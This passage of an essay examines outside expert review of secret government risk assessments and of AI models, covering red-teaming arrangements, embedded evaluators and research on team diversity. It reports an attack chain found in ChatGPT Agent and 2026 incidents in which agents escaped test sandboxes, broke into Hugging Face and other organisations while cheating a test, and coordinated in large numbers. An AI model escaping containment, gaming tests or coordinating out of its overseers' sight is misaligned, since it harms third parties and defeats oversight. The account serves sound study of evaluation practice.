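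The Academy made 13 recommendations. It wanted a range of scenarios for each risk, and a separate but linked process for "chronic" risks, which build up slowly. It thought likelihood should no longer be the main basis for setting priorities, because officials could not estimate it reliably for every risk. It asked the government to review the assessment's security classification so that more experts could contribute, and to involve outside experts throughout the process. Its most radical proposal was to try out a chart that plotted each risk's impact against the country's preparedness for it instead of against its likelihood.

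Its independence had limits. Gideon Henderson, chief scientific adviser at the environment department, told the Lords committee that he and his Home Office counterpart sat on the review board and had suggested outside experts for it. Their departments were responsible for some of the risks in the assessment. The UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) twice described the review as "semi-independent", which seems fair. Officials who know the system can stop reviewers from wasting months on a misunderstanding, but can also steer reviewers towards changes that suit the officials' departments.

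### What changed, and what stayed secret

The UK Government revised the assessment in 2022. Its resilience framework, published that December, described a new process with a longer timescale, multiple scenarios and external challenge. The public could see more of the result in 2023, when the government for the first time based the *National Risk Register* directly on the classified assessment and gave it the same structure. The register described 89 risks, and in it the government claimed to have declassified more information than ever before.

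One of the changes shows how much an outsider can now check with public information alone. The government extended the period over which it assesses likelihood from two years to five for accidents and natural hazards, but kept two years for malicious threats. It scores both by the chance that the worst case happens at least once in the period. Suppose that a flood and a terrorist attack each have a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year, independently of other years. Over five years the flood's chance is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent, which scores 4 out of 5 for likelihood. Over two years the attack's chance is 1 − 0.98², or about 4 per cent, which scores 3. The flood therefore sits higher on the chart even though the two events are equally likely in any given year.

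The government explains the difference by saying it is more confident about forecasting hazards over a longer period than the intentions of enemies. But the difference prevents the like-for-like comparison that the government says the common scale allows. Outsiders can raise this objection using only the published method and simple arithmetic.

The Academy's influence on the new edition is hard to separate from that of others. In *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* (2023), the University of Sheffield attributed the declassification to the work of the review team led by Joan Cordiner, one of its own professors. The government credited the Academy with external challenge but said the Lords inquiry had also informed the changes, and the peers had asked for more openness in stronger terms than the Academy had. We can more confidently trace the separation of chronic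 risks to the Academy, which had recommended exactly that.

In making that change, the government took chronic risks out of the register before the separate process for them was ready. Climate change was the most conspicuous omission, and Civil Service World's *Climate change dropped from government risk register* drew attention to it. The Academy had asked for a "separate but linked" process, so the fault was more in how the government carried out the advice than in the advice itself. The proposal to demote likelihood had less effect, and the 2023 chart still plotted likelihood against impact.

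The register now had a section on conflict, which partly answered Blagden's complaint, but some of the secrecy remained. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, noted that the public version gave no scores for an attack on a NATO member or for a conventional or nuclear attack on the United Kingdom. Outsiders could see that the government had considered war but could not tell whether it ranked war too low. The UK Government has since replaced the 2023 register with a 2025 edition.

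The government also had not settled how outsiders would challenge the assessment in future. The Lords committee had proposed a permanent office with its own expert advisory council, and ministers promised only to consider it. In a House of Lords debate on the subject in January 2023, the committee's chair, James Arbuthnot, welcomed the resilience framework as a good start but complained that it was "shy about our suggestion of independent challenge".

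### What access costs

When a question depends on secret facts, an outside expert has to see them, and the commissioning official should expect several drawbacks from giving that access.

Outsiders can wait months for access to secret information. The Lords committee was formed in October 2020 but didn't see the assessment until the following June, the month of its last public hearing. By then it had questioned nearly all of its 85 witnesses without knowing what was in the document. The committee included former defence ministers and still waited eight months, so an academic without such connections can't expect to get access much faster. Vetting takes time even when nobody objects to the request, and Vallance warned the peers that the later advice arrives, the harder it is for officials to take it.

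Requiring clearance also narrows the pool of outside experts. The higher levels of British vetting normally require years of UK residence, which rules out many foreign specialists, and some people will not accept inquiries into their finances and private lives. Outsiders who have held a clearance before are the easiest to clear. Harwood remarked that most of the witnesses beside him had worked in government before joining universities. A team drawn only from former insiders may share the assumptions it is supposed to test.

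Outsiders also face limits on what they can publish. The peers used the risk assessment to check their conclusions once they had seen it, but their report did not discuss its contents, so readers have to take their word that much of the secrecy was unnecessary. Even the Livermore physicists, who had started with no secrets, could not publish their work, because American atomic-energy law restricts information about weapon design no matter who produces it. An academic whose career depends on publishing may reasonably decline such work.

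The subtlest harm of access to secret information is that it can change how the outsider thinks. According to Daniel Ellsberg's memoir *Secrets* (2002), Ellsberg, a RAND Corporation analyst who held many high clearances, warned Henry Kissinger about this in late 1968, when Kissinger was about to leave Harvard for the White House. He said Kissinger would at first feel foolish for having written about these subjects without the secret material, but would soon think everyone else foolish for lacking it. When an expert without a clearance spoke to him, Kissinger would wonder what the man would say if he had seen the secret material, and so would stop learning from him. This is only one man's account of a conversation, but the danger it describes doesn't depend on loyalty or pay, and a short contract offers little protection against it.

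A commissioning official can avoid some of these problems by offering less than full access. Many reviews could use the Livermore arrangement, in which people who held the secrets answered written questions from people who did not. AI companies face a similar choice when they decide how much of an unreleased model to open to government testers. Officials can also lower the classification of the parts that need no protection, as the Academy recommended. If a team must see everything, its members can write down their objections based on the public material before they open the secret files. If they later drop an objection, they should be able to point to the fact that answered it.

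## Outside specialists in government tests of AI models

A government that wants to test an AI model before its release has to ask the company that built it for access. The company decides who may use the model and which safeguards to switch off. The government also needs people who can recognise a dangerous answer, and many of them work in weapons laboratories and universities. A warhead designer can judge whether a model's advice on warheads would work, but may not know how to get that advice from a model that refuses to give it. Few people are good at that, and AI companies employ many of them.

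The UK and the US each have a body that tries to bring these skills together. The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) succeeded a similar American institute. Staff at both bodies work for the government but are outsiders to the companies whose models they test. They get access to restricted systems by agreement, which makes them vetted specialists.

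AI companies have the same shortage of experts. OpenAI told the US standards agency in its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) that any single organisation would struggle to hire leading experts in every subject relevant to AI safety. The company had recently tested whether its GPT-4 model made it easier to find dangerous information about biological threats. Some participants used only the internet, while others also had the model, which gave at most a mild advantage, too small to be conclusive. Outside biosecurity experts had helped to design the tasks, and without them OpenAI might have tested participants on questions that no real attacker would ask.

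The US institute also looked outside for testing skill, choosing Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, as its first independent evaluator. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, the two would design tests together, Scale would run them, and developers could choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale argued that a government would find it slow and expensive to build its own testing facilities. The argument is plausible, though Scale had a commercial interest in making it. Letting developers choose whether to share results is harder to defend, because they could withhold the ones officials most needed to see.

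### One test from agreement to report

In July 2025, under a voluntary agreement, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI and OpenAI had worked together for more than a year to measure what OpenAI's models could do in fields such as hacking, chemistry and biology, and they extended the arrangement to testing the security of a product.

OpenAI gave the CAISI team early access, which helped it learn how the system fitted together. The team later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought them useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. They then found a way past those protections, and the complete attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and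 impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to.

CAISI reported the flaws to OpenAI, which fixed them within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. OpenAI published its account in September.

This finding was usable because the people who received it could fix the product. Waiting to publish until the repair was done also protected users. But OpenAI was describing a test of its own product and had an incentive to choose an example that ended well. Because the agreement was voluntary, readers can't be sure they would have heard about a test that ended badly.

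### Four arrangements

OpenAI gave the UK institute deeper access in the same period. The institute tested safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and in GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. TMCnet reports that the company supplied internal policy documents, prototypes and versions of its models with some protections removed. The two teams met weekly, and the institute produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI made engineering changes, retrained models and changed how it enforced its policies.

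Removing a model's protections helps a tester interpret a harmless answer. A safeguard may have blocked a dangerous answer, or the model may not have known anything dangerous. In the first case, the public depends on the safeguard continuing to work. CAISI's test of the released agent showed what an attacker could do to customers that week, which is a separate issue, so neither kind of access can replace the other.

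The US National Nuclear Security Administration had a harder problem working with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because the agency could not share classified weapons information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic described their solution in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025). The agency's specialists helped the company build a classifier, a program that sorts dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. It sorted 96 per cent correctly in preliminary tests, and Anthropic put it into use on Claude. The company published much less about what the specialists found when they questioned the models themselves, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous the models were without the classifier.

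The European Union's arrangement has a firmer legal basis. The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel's experts must be independent of AI companies, and they can send the office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may also appoint them, or other independent experts, to evaluate a model on its behalf, and it can demand access for that purpose, including to source code. However, the Commission does not have to act on an alert. Its powers to enforce the rules on these models were due to start only in August 2026, so the panel has had little time to show what it can achieve.

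A company can lawfully refuse CAISI's requests, but not the Commission's. It can still do no more than the law requires, so the EU may find it easier to get access than to learn much from it. A legal right to source code is a poor substitute for engineers who answer questions every week. The British and American bodies have obtained that kind of help through goodwill, which a company can withdraw after an unwelcome report.

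### How OpenAI chooses its testers

Government bodies, private groups and individual experts all test OpenAI's models. In its response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the company listed as outside testers the American and British institutes and three private groups: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company recruits individual experts.

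OpenAI's own staff usually decide first what needs testing, because they have seen the early results and know what the model is supposed to do. They ask what might go wrong, who might cause it and whom it would hurt, and then look for outsiders with relevant backgrounds. For GPT-4, they gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and the risk that the model might act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, which makes images, they put more weight on experience of misinformation and bias. They may also consider age, gender, education, location and language. The outsiders can then add subjects that the staff missed.

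Outside testers' work has changed products. Testers found ways around DALL-E's ban on sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguard before release. During tests of GPT-4o's speech feature, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, so OpenAI built a safeguard and a repeatable test for the problem. The company prefers to turn testers' discoveries into automatic tests, which remain useful after the testers leave, because testers are expensive and available only briefly.

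OpenAI also chooses which version of the model the testers see. An early version without safeguards shows what dangers the company must deal with, but testers may spend weeks on faults that will be gone before release. Testers get the most accurate view of what customers will encounter from the finished product, but by then customers are already using it.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several limits of red teaming. Findings go out of date as the model changes. The work is expensive, and repeated exposure to disturbing material can harm testers. Criminals can learn from a successful attack if it leaks, and early access may give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. They also warn that as models improve, testers will need to know more to judge whether an answer is dangerous. That seems the most serious limit for governments, because it shrinks an already small pool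 of specialists.

Another difficulty arises if the company's staff list their concerns before choosing testers, because they may never invite the person who would have raised a different one. Allowing testers to add to the list helps only if one of them knows about the missing subject. Ahmad and colleagues accept that red teaming needs thresholds set by people outside the company and a way of holding developers to account for what testers find. In 2024 they could offer neither, and a company can't reasonably provide them for itself.

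### Why the results are hard to compare

An official who receives red-team reports on two models will want to know which is safer. In December 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on AI testing, where participants from universities, government and industry agreed that the field had no settled best practices. CSET (2025) concluded from the discussion that red teaming, as then practised, could prove that a weakness exists but could not show that there are none or quantify the danger.

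A test that finds no dangerous answers is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in every thousand prompts of a certain kind, and a team tries 500 of them at random. The team has about a 61 per cent chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of seeing no dangerous answer. Skilled testers don't choose prompts at random and should do better, but nobody knows how much better. Their success depends on who they are, how long they have and which version of the model they test, so two reports can differ even when the models are equally safe. For the same reason, the dozen British reports and CAISI's two vulnerabilities can't be compared directly.

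CSET suggested some partial remedies. To test a safeguard, the team could always test the same model without it too, and use the difference in results to measure the safeguard's effect. Testers could also record the edit distance between prompts, roughly the number of letter or word changes needed to turn one into another. A safeguard that fails after a trivial change to a prompt is probably weaker than one that fails only after extensive rewriting. These measures would help most in comparing successive versions of the same model. They would help less in comparing companies, which may not agree on what counts as a dangerous answer.

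Like Majumdar and colleagues, CSET thought that testing only the model was too narrow. It gave the example of a hacker who gets help from a model. The damage depends partly on the network under attack, which a team that only questions the model never sees.

The field had not solved these problems by September 2026. Alex Mallen, of the non-profit Redwood Research, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to draw conclusions from results that apply much beyond the test setting. Systems in which several AI agents work together had already caused real trouble, and Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, thought evaluations were becoming less accurate as testers moved from single models to these systems.

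### When a test does damage

To find out whether a model can break into computers, testers have to let it try, normally in a sealed environment with imitation targets. In 2026 this isolation failed at both leading American developers. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from supposedly closed test environments and had got into the systems of real organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anadolu Agency put the number of organisations at three and described the tests as misconfigured.

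One explanation for the Hugging Face attack is a misconfigured test, a mistake by whoever set it up that a more careful engineer can prevent next time. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed management. When the state sued OpenAI in November, he called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The court has not yet tested these claims, but if there were anything like 80 incidents, a few careless settings would be unlikely to explain them all.

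When a government hires outsiders to test a model, each contractor or university that runs the tests on its own computers becomes another place from which the model may escape. A biologist who is excellent at judging a model's answers may know nothing about confining it. Before the test begins, the commissioning official should settle who is responsible for containment and who will tell the victim if containment fails.

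### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked, which suggests that stealing the answers was a lesser aim.

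According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first allowed the three investigators only two days on site, and further invitations brought the total to six. They had far too much material to analyse themselves, so they gave much of the work to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article's sharpest criticisms of the investigation came from the investigators themselves.

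The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the conclusion about motive, which depended on interpreting what the agents had written. Still, the public learned a good deal that it would otherwise have had to rely on OpenAI for. The team lacked time and people, which more independence would not have provided.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more lasting arrangement in which independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which developers agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord leaves private groups to provide much of the scrutiny that might otherwise come from a regulator.

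The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking a right to approve the full text of reports. The companies' worry about rivals is reasonable, but the way a company trains a model can be both a valuable trade secret and the best evidence of whether the model is dangerous, so redacting it may also remove that evidence.

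Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can redact narrow kinds of information, and METR may object publicly without revealing what the company removed.

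Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three levels, and evaluators at the lowest investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started at that level by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report. Anthropic says it reserves approval rights while new evaluators learn how its models work. That may be sensible, but a reader who sees only the words "independent evaluator" will not know what kind of independence the evaluator had.

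METR published its first assessment under the new terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because a company whose models do much of the work of building their successors might advance faster than anyone can check. The evaluators said they could share their highest-level conclusions freely. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers catch up. The evaluators published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the hidden material had more than one plausible interpretation.

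Readers have to take much of this on trust, as they did the British peers' view of the secret risk assessment. METR's record gives them some reason to do so. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and the questions in a survey of how staff used the model. Readers could follow that argument because it concerned Anthropic's reasoning, but the November conclusions depend much more on evidence readers can't see.

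Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for the state, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation, which can lapse. METR does refuse payment for these assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, METR's donors include the UK AI Security Institute, so a government can support outside scrutiny without running the tests itself. Anthropic pays Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator, and already runs a joint business group with it.

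OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four groups and much narrower terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | One training run, a smaller scope than METR had proposed |
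| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Several AI safety researchers said OpenAI's new safety program fell well short of what Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but pointed out that none would check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI answered that embedded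 assessment has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they may ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

The rules on conversations may be more restrictive than those on documents. Apollo can't publish what it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. This rule protects the company from gossip and misunderstanding, but an assessor who hears about a concern that was never written down may be unable to prove it without OpenAI's confirmation.

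Employees also have reason to be careful. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but either way a cautious employee may well decide to say nothing to an assessor.

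Apollo has promised to list in its reports the questions it could not assess. A government institute that has its own agreement with OpenAI could use that list to decide what to test next.

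## Mix: how different backgrounds change what a team finds

Governments that test AI models put weapons scientists together with people who are good at getting past a model's refusals, because each notices things the other would miss. In a useful mix, the members' blind spots overlap as little as possible, so when one person overlooks a flaw, someone else has a good chance of seeing it.

Job titles are a poor guide to what a person will overlook. An economist and an engineer may have learned to model a disaster in the same way, and so leave out the same things. Two virologists may overlook quite different things if one has spent her career doing experiments and the other has inspected laboratories. Age, sex and nationality can affect people's experiences, and so what they notice, but a commissioning official can't use them to predict what a particular person will miss.

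A group can also look more varied to its members than to a foreigner. In 2015 The Diplomat complained that nearly all the scholars on Zenko's reading list about red teams were American or had made their careers in American institutions. It argued that such a list gives "a sense of diversity where there is none". A panel of professors from six departments of one university could have the same weakness, as could a team that covers many disciplines but comes from one side of a dispute.

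### A worked example

Suppose a plan contains 100 flaws (all the numbers in this example are invented). Sixty are kind A, such as errors in procedures that the staff use every day. The other 40 are kind B, such as enemy moves that the planners never considered. An insider finds each A flaw with probability 0.5 and each B flaw with probability 0.05. For an outsider, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4. Everyone searches independently.

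A flaw escapes the team only if every member misses it, so the probabilities of missing it multiply. With two insiders and two outsiders, an A flaw escapes with probability 0.5² × 0.8² = 0.16, and a B flaw with probability 0.95² × 0.6² ≈ 0.325. The team can expect to find 0.84 × 60 + 0.675 × 40, or about 77 flaws. The same calculation for every possible team of four gives:

| Team | A flaws found | B flaws found | Total |
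|---|---|---|---|
| Four insiders | 56 | 7 | 64 |
| Three insiders, one outsider | 54 | 19 | 73 |
| Two insiders, two outsiders | 50 | 27 | 77 |
| One insider, three outsiders | 45 | 32 | 76 |
| Four outsiders | 35 | 35 | 70 |

The table's totals come from unrounded figures. Most of the benefit comes from the first outsider, who raises the team's total by about ten flaws. The second raises it by another four, and a third lowers it slightly. An insider working alone finds 32 flaws on average and an outsider 28, so an official who chose candidates by individual score would pick four insiders, the weakest team in the table.

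How much a team finds depends heavily on its members' independence. If the two outsiders on the mixed team had trained together and missed exactly the same flaws, they would count as one person, and the total would fall from 77 to 66. Adding hundreds of people, as a public exercise does, helps only to the extent that they don't all try the same things.

The mixed team may also produce findings that officials can't use, perhaps because the outsiders don't know what the department has power to change. If 90 per cent of the four insiders' findings are usable, they produce about 57 usable findings. The mixed team beats that only if more than 74 per cent of its findings are usable. But the two insiders on the mixed team would find about 49 flaws on their own, and there is no obvious reason why those findings should become less usable. If 90 per cent of them are still usable, the mixed team comes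 out ahead if more than about 47 per cent of the extra flaws that only the outsiders found are usable. Outside experts can therefore be worth including even if officials can't use half of the extra flaws they find.

### The diversity theorem

The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page made the best-known general claim of this kind in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They simulated a search for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each problem solver was a short program with three step lengths, for example 1, 4 and 11. It checked the values that many places ahead, in that order, moved whenever it found a higher one, and stopped when none of its steps led to a higher value. In a group, each solver started where the previous one had stopped, and the search ended when no member could reach a higher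 value.

Hong and Page ranked all possible solvers and compared the ten best with ten chosen at random. Over 50 trials, with steps of up to 12 places, the random groups reached an average value of 94.5 and the groups of top scorers 92.6. The top scorers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. When the groups had 20 members, the random ones led by less than a point, because a larger group of top scorers was more varied.

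The random groups, however, were made up of solvers almost as able as the best ones. In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 working alone and the worst scored 84.3. A ministry that picked its red team at random from the population would lose much more ability.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain the result. They assumed that no solver makes an answer worse, that none always finds the best answer, and that whenever an answer falls short of the best, some solver can improve it. They also assumed that one solver is better on average than the others. Under these conditions, for some group sizes, a randomly drawn group beats an equally large group of top scorers. Page later wrote that the claim was true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true".

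The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that the theorem's assumptions already contain its conclusion. If all the solvers together never get stuck, and the best one sometimes does when working alone, then all of them together must do better. To turn this into a statement about two groups of equal size, the theorem needs multiple copies of each solver, which a ministry recruiting experts does not have. Thompson illustrated the role of the copies with a die whose six faces stand for six solvers. If you throw it 50 times, the resulting group of 50 almost certainly includes all six. If you throw it 10,000 times and keep the best 50, they will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver, and together they achieve no more than one copy would.

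She also found that the theorem fails unless every possible answer has a different value, a condition Hong and Page had not stated. That error was easy to repair, but the identical top scorers are a more serious problem. Hong and Page's original paper called them an artefact of the simplified version, and said that in a more general one the best solvers would be similar rather than identical. This is a fair defence of the idea, but it doesn't settle how similar the best people in a real field are.

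The simulation held up better. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, reran it on 1,000 random landscapes, and the random group won 97.6 per cent of the time. Thompson had found that groups with the greatest possible "diversity" did worse than the median random group, and concluded that randomness explained the random groups' success. Grim and colleagues replied that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones. The disagreement may come partly from how Hong and Page measured diversity. They compared the solvers' step lengths position by position, so a solver with steps of 5, 6 and 9 counted as completely different from one with steps of 9, 5 and 6. A group could get a perfect diversity score even if its members tried much the same things, and counting job titles has the same problem.

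Grim and colleagues had a different objection, which matters more to anyone choosing experts. The values in the original simulation were random, so the top scorers on one problem were just the luckiest and had no advantage on the next. But an expert who can judge the fuel efficiency of this year's cars should be able to judge next year's too. When they gave neighbouring points similar values, so that skill carried over between problems, groups of experts typically beat more diverse groups. The result also depended on how the members worked together and how many methods were available to them.

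This suggests that a red team most needs people with varied backgrounds when a problem is so irregular that past success is a poor guide. Predicting an enemy's next move is probably that kind of problem, unlike calculating the strength of a bridge.

In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) was harsher than Thompson and proved an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity", from assumptions he considered more realistic. But one of his small examples is a good guide to recruitment. It has four possible answers, worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, and three people, here called Ann, Ben and Carol. Ann can get from ¼ to ½ and from ¾ to 1. Ben can only get from ½ to ¾, and Carol can only get from ¼ to ½. If they start from each answer equally often, the answers Ann reaches average 0.75, while Ben's and Carol's average 0.69 each.

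Ann gets stuck at ½, where Ben can help, so together they always reach the best answer. Adding Carol to Ann doesn't help, because Ann can already do everything Carol does. Ben and Carol have the same score, so an official couldn't use a test of individual ability to decide which of them to hire.

Romaniega concluded that Hong and Page's theorem depends on having someone who can make progress where the others fail, and that "diversity" is the wrong word for this. The objection is partly about wording, since having few shared blind spots means the same thing. But the wording matters when people cite the theorem to support hiring for variety in general. Hong and Page distinguished differences in how people solve problems from differences in identity, such as race or age, and warned that groups with varied identities often have more conflict and poorer communication.

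Simulations cannot settle how often this happens among people. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the models and judged that they do not provide reliable evidence of whether or when diversity beats ability. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes a direct test by Krause and colleagues, in which the prediction held when people estimated the number of marbles in a jar but failed when the same people tackled an abstract statistical problem.

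### What studies of work teams find

Research on real teams gives little reason to expect that diversity alone will improve performance much. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. The average correlation between a team's diversity and its performance was 0.024, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both are normally distributed, a team with above-average diversity has about a 51 per cent chance of above-average performance.

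The correlation was positive but tiny for all three kinds of diversity: 0.014 for demographic diversity, such as age and gender; 0.020 for what the researchers called cognitive diversity; and 0.042 for job-related diversity, such as members' different functions in a company. The demographic figure may even be too high, because significant negative results seem to have been less likely to be published.

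The correlation between diversity and performance was 0.058 in research and development teams, whose work is closer to a red team's, and 0.020 in other teams. Even at the higher correlation, a team with above-average diversity has only about a 52 per cent chance of above-average performance. Some earlier meta-analyses reported larger effects from fewer results. In 2009 Hülsheger and colleagues found correlations of 0.15 for job-relevant diversity and −0.13 for diversity of background, based on only 23 results.

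The average correlation is near zero, but it varies widely between settings. Wallrich and colleagues estimated that in 80 per cent of settings the true correlation lies between about −0.17 and 0.22, so variety may harm some teams and help others. They tested many possible explanations, including the complexity of the task and how long the team had existed, but none of the factors they had planned to test explained much of the variation.

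These averages may not apply directly to red teams. Nearly half the studies concerned management teams, which have to agree on one course of action. A red team can list every member's objections, so it may be enough for one member to find a problem. Researchers also measured cognitive diversity mostly by members' education level and degree subject. Two people with different degrees may miss the same things, and few of these studies recorded what each member had missed.

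A team can lose the benefit of even a well-chosen mix during discussion. In experiments that give each member some facts the others lack, groups tend to spend their time on the facts everyone has. An outsider may mention a useful observation once, only for the team to drop it. A red team can reduce this risk by having members search separately and write down what they find before they meet, which also makes their searches more independent.

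### Biologists, programmers and novices

Mixed backgrounds may be especially useful in biosecurity, because few people know both how organisms work and how an attacker thinks. In *Red Teaming the Biological Sciences for Deliberate Threats*, Zhang and Gronvall (2020) reviewed past simulations and vulnerability probes and proposed adding analytical tools to the UK Ministry of Defence's framework. They think playing the adversary helps a team avoid assuming that the adversary thinks as its own side does. They also discussed how hard it is to model biological agents realistically at a reasonable cost. A regional specialist might help a team with the adversary's reasoning, and a microbiologist might help with the model.

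Khan and Thorat (2026), in *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, describe a gap between life scientists and AI developers much like the one that government model testers face. They cite Fabio Urbina and his colleagues, who worked on drug discovery software and showed that it could also design chemical weapons. The developers knew the software as well as anyone and had the skill to investigate this use, but they had not considered it until a conference on chemical and biological weapons invited them to speak about misuse.

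In another case, computer scientists led by Peter Ney tried an attack that most biologists would not have considered. They encoded malicious software in a strand of DNA and used it to take control of the computer that processed the sequence. Khan and Thorat describe this as a serious vulnerability, but Ney's team had put the weakness into the processing program themselves. Their experiment proved that such an attack was possible, but it did not show that any laboratory was open to it.

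Bruce Wittmann and his colleagues combined the two fields more directly. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. Wittmann's group tested several of these programs on AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins, and some got through. The group then developed a patch that caught 97 per cent of them. Biologists alone might not have thought to use AI this way, and programmers would have struggled to judge which redesigned proteins were likely to remain dangerous.

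These successes are encouraging, but none of the researchers set up a second team with a different mix of people for comparison. RAND came closer in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest. Small teams played attackers and wrote plans, some with only the internet and others with an AI chatbot as well. Experts scored the plans, and the chatbot made no statistically significant difference to how workable they were.

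RAND also ran three teams with narrower backgrounds. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI. The third was highly experienced with AI models but had no background in biology or operations, and it did unusually well. Mouton and colleagues credited its members' careful reading of published scientific papers rather than their skill with the chatbot. They thought the result suggested that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

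This was only one team, so its success may reflect three unusually diligent people. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt staffing a team by specialism, since someone reading the members' CVs would not have predicted that they would do well, or why.

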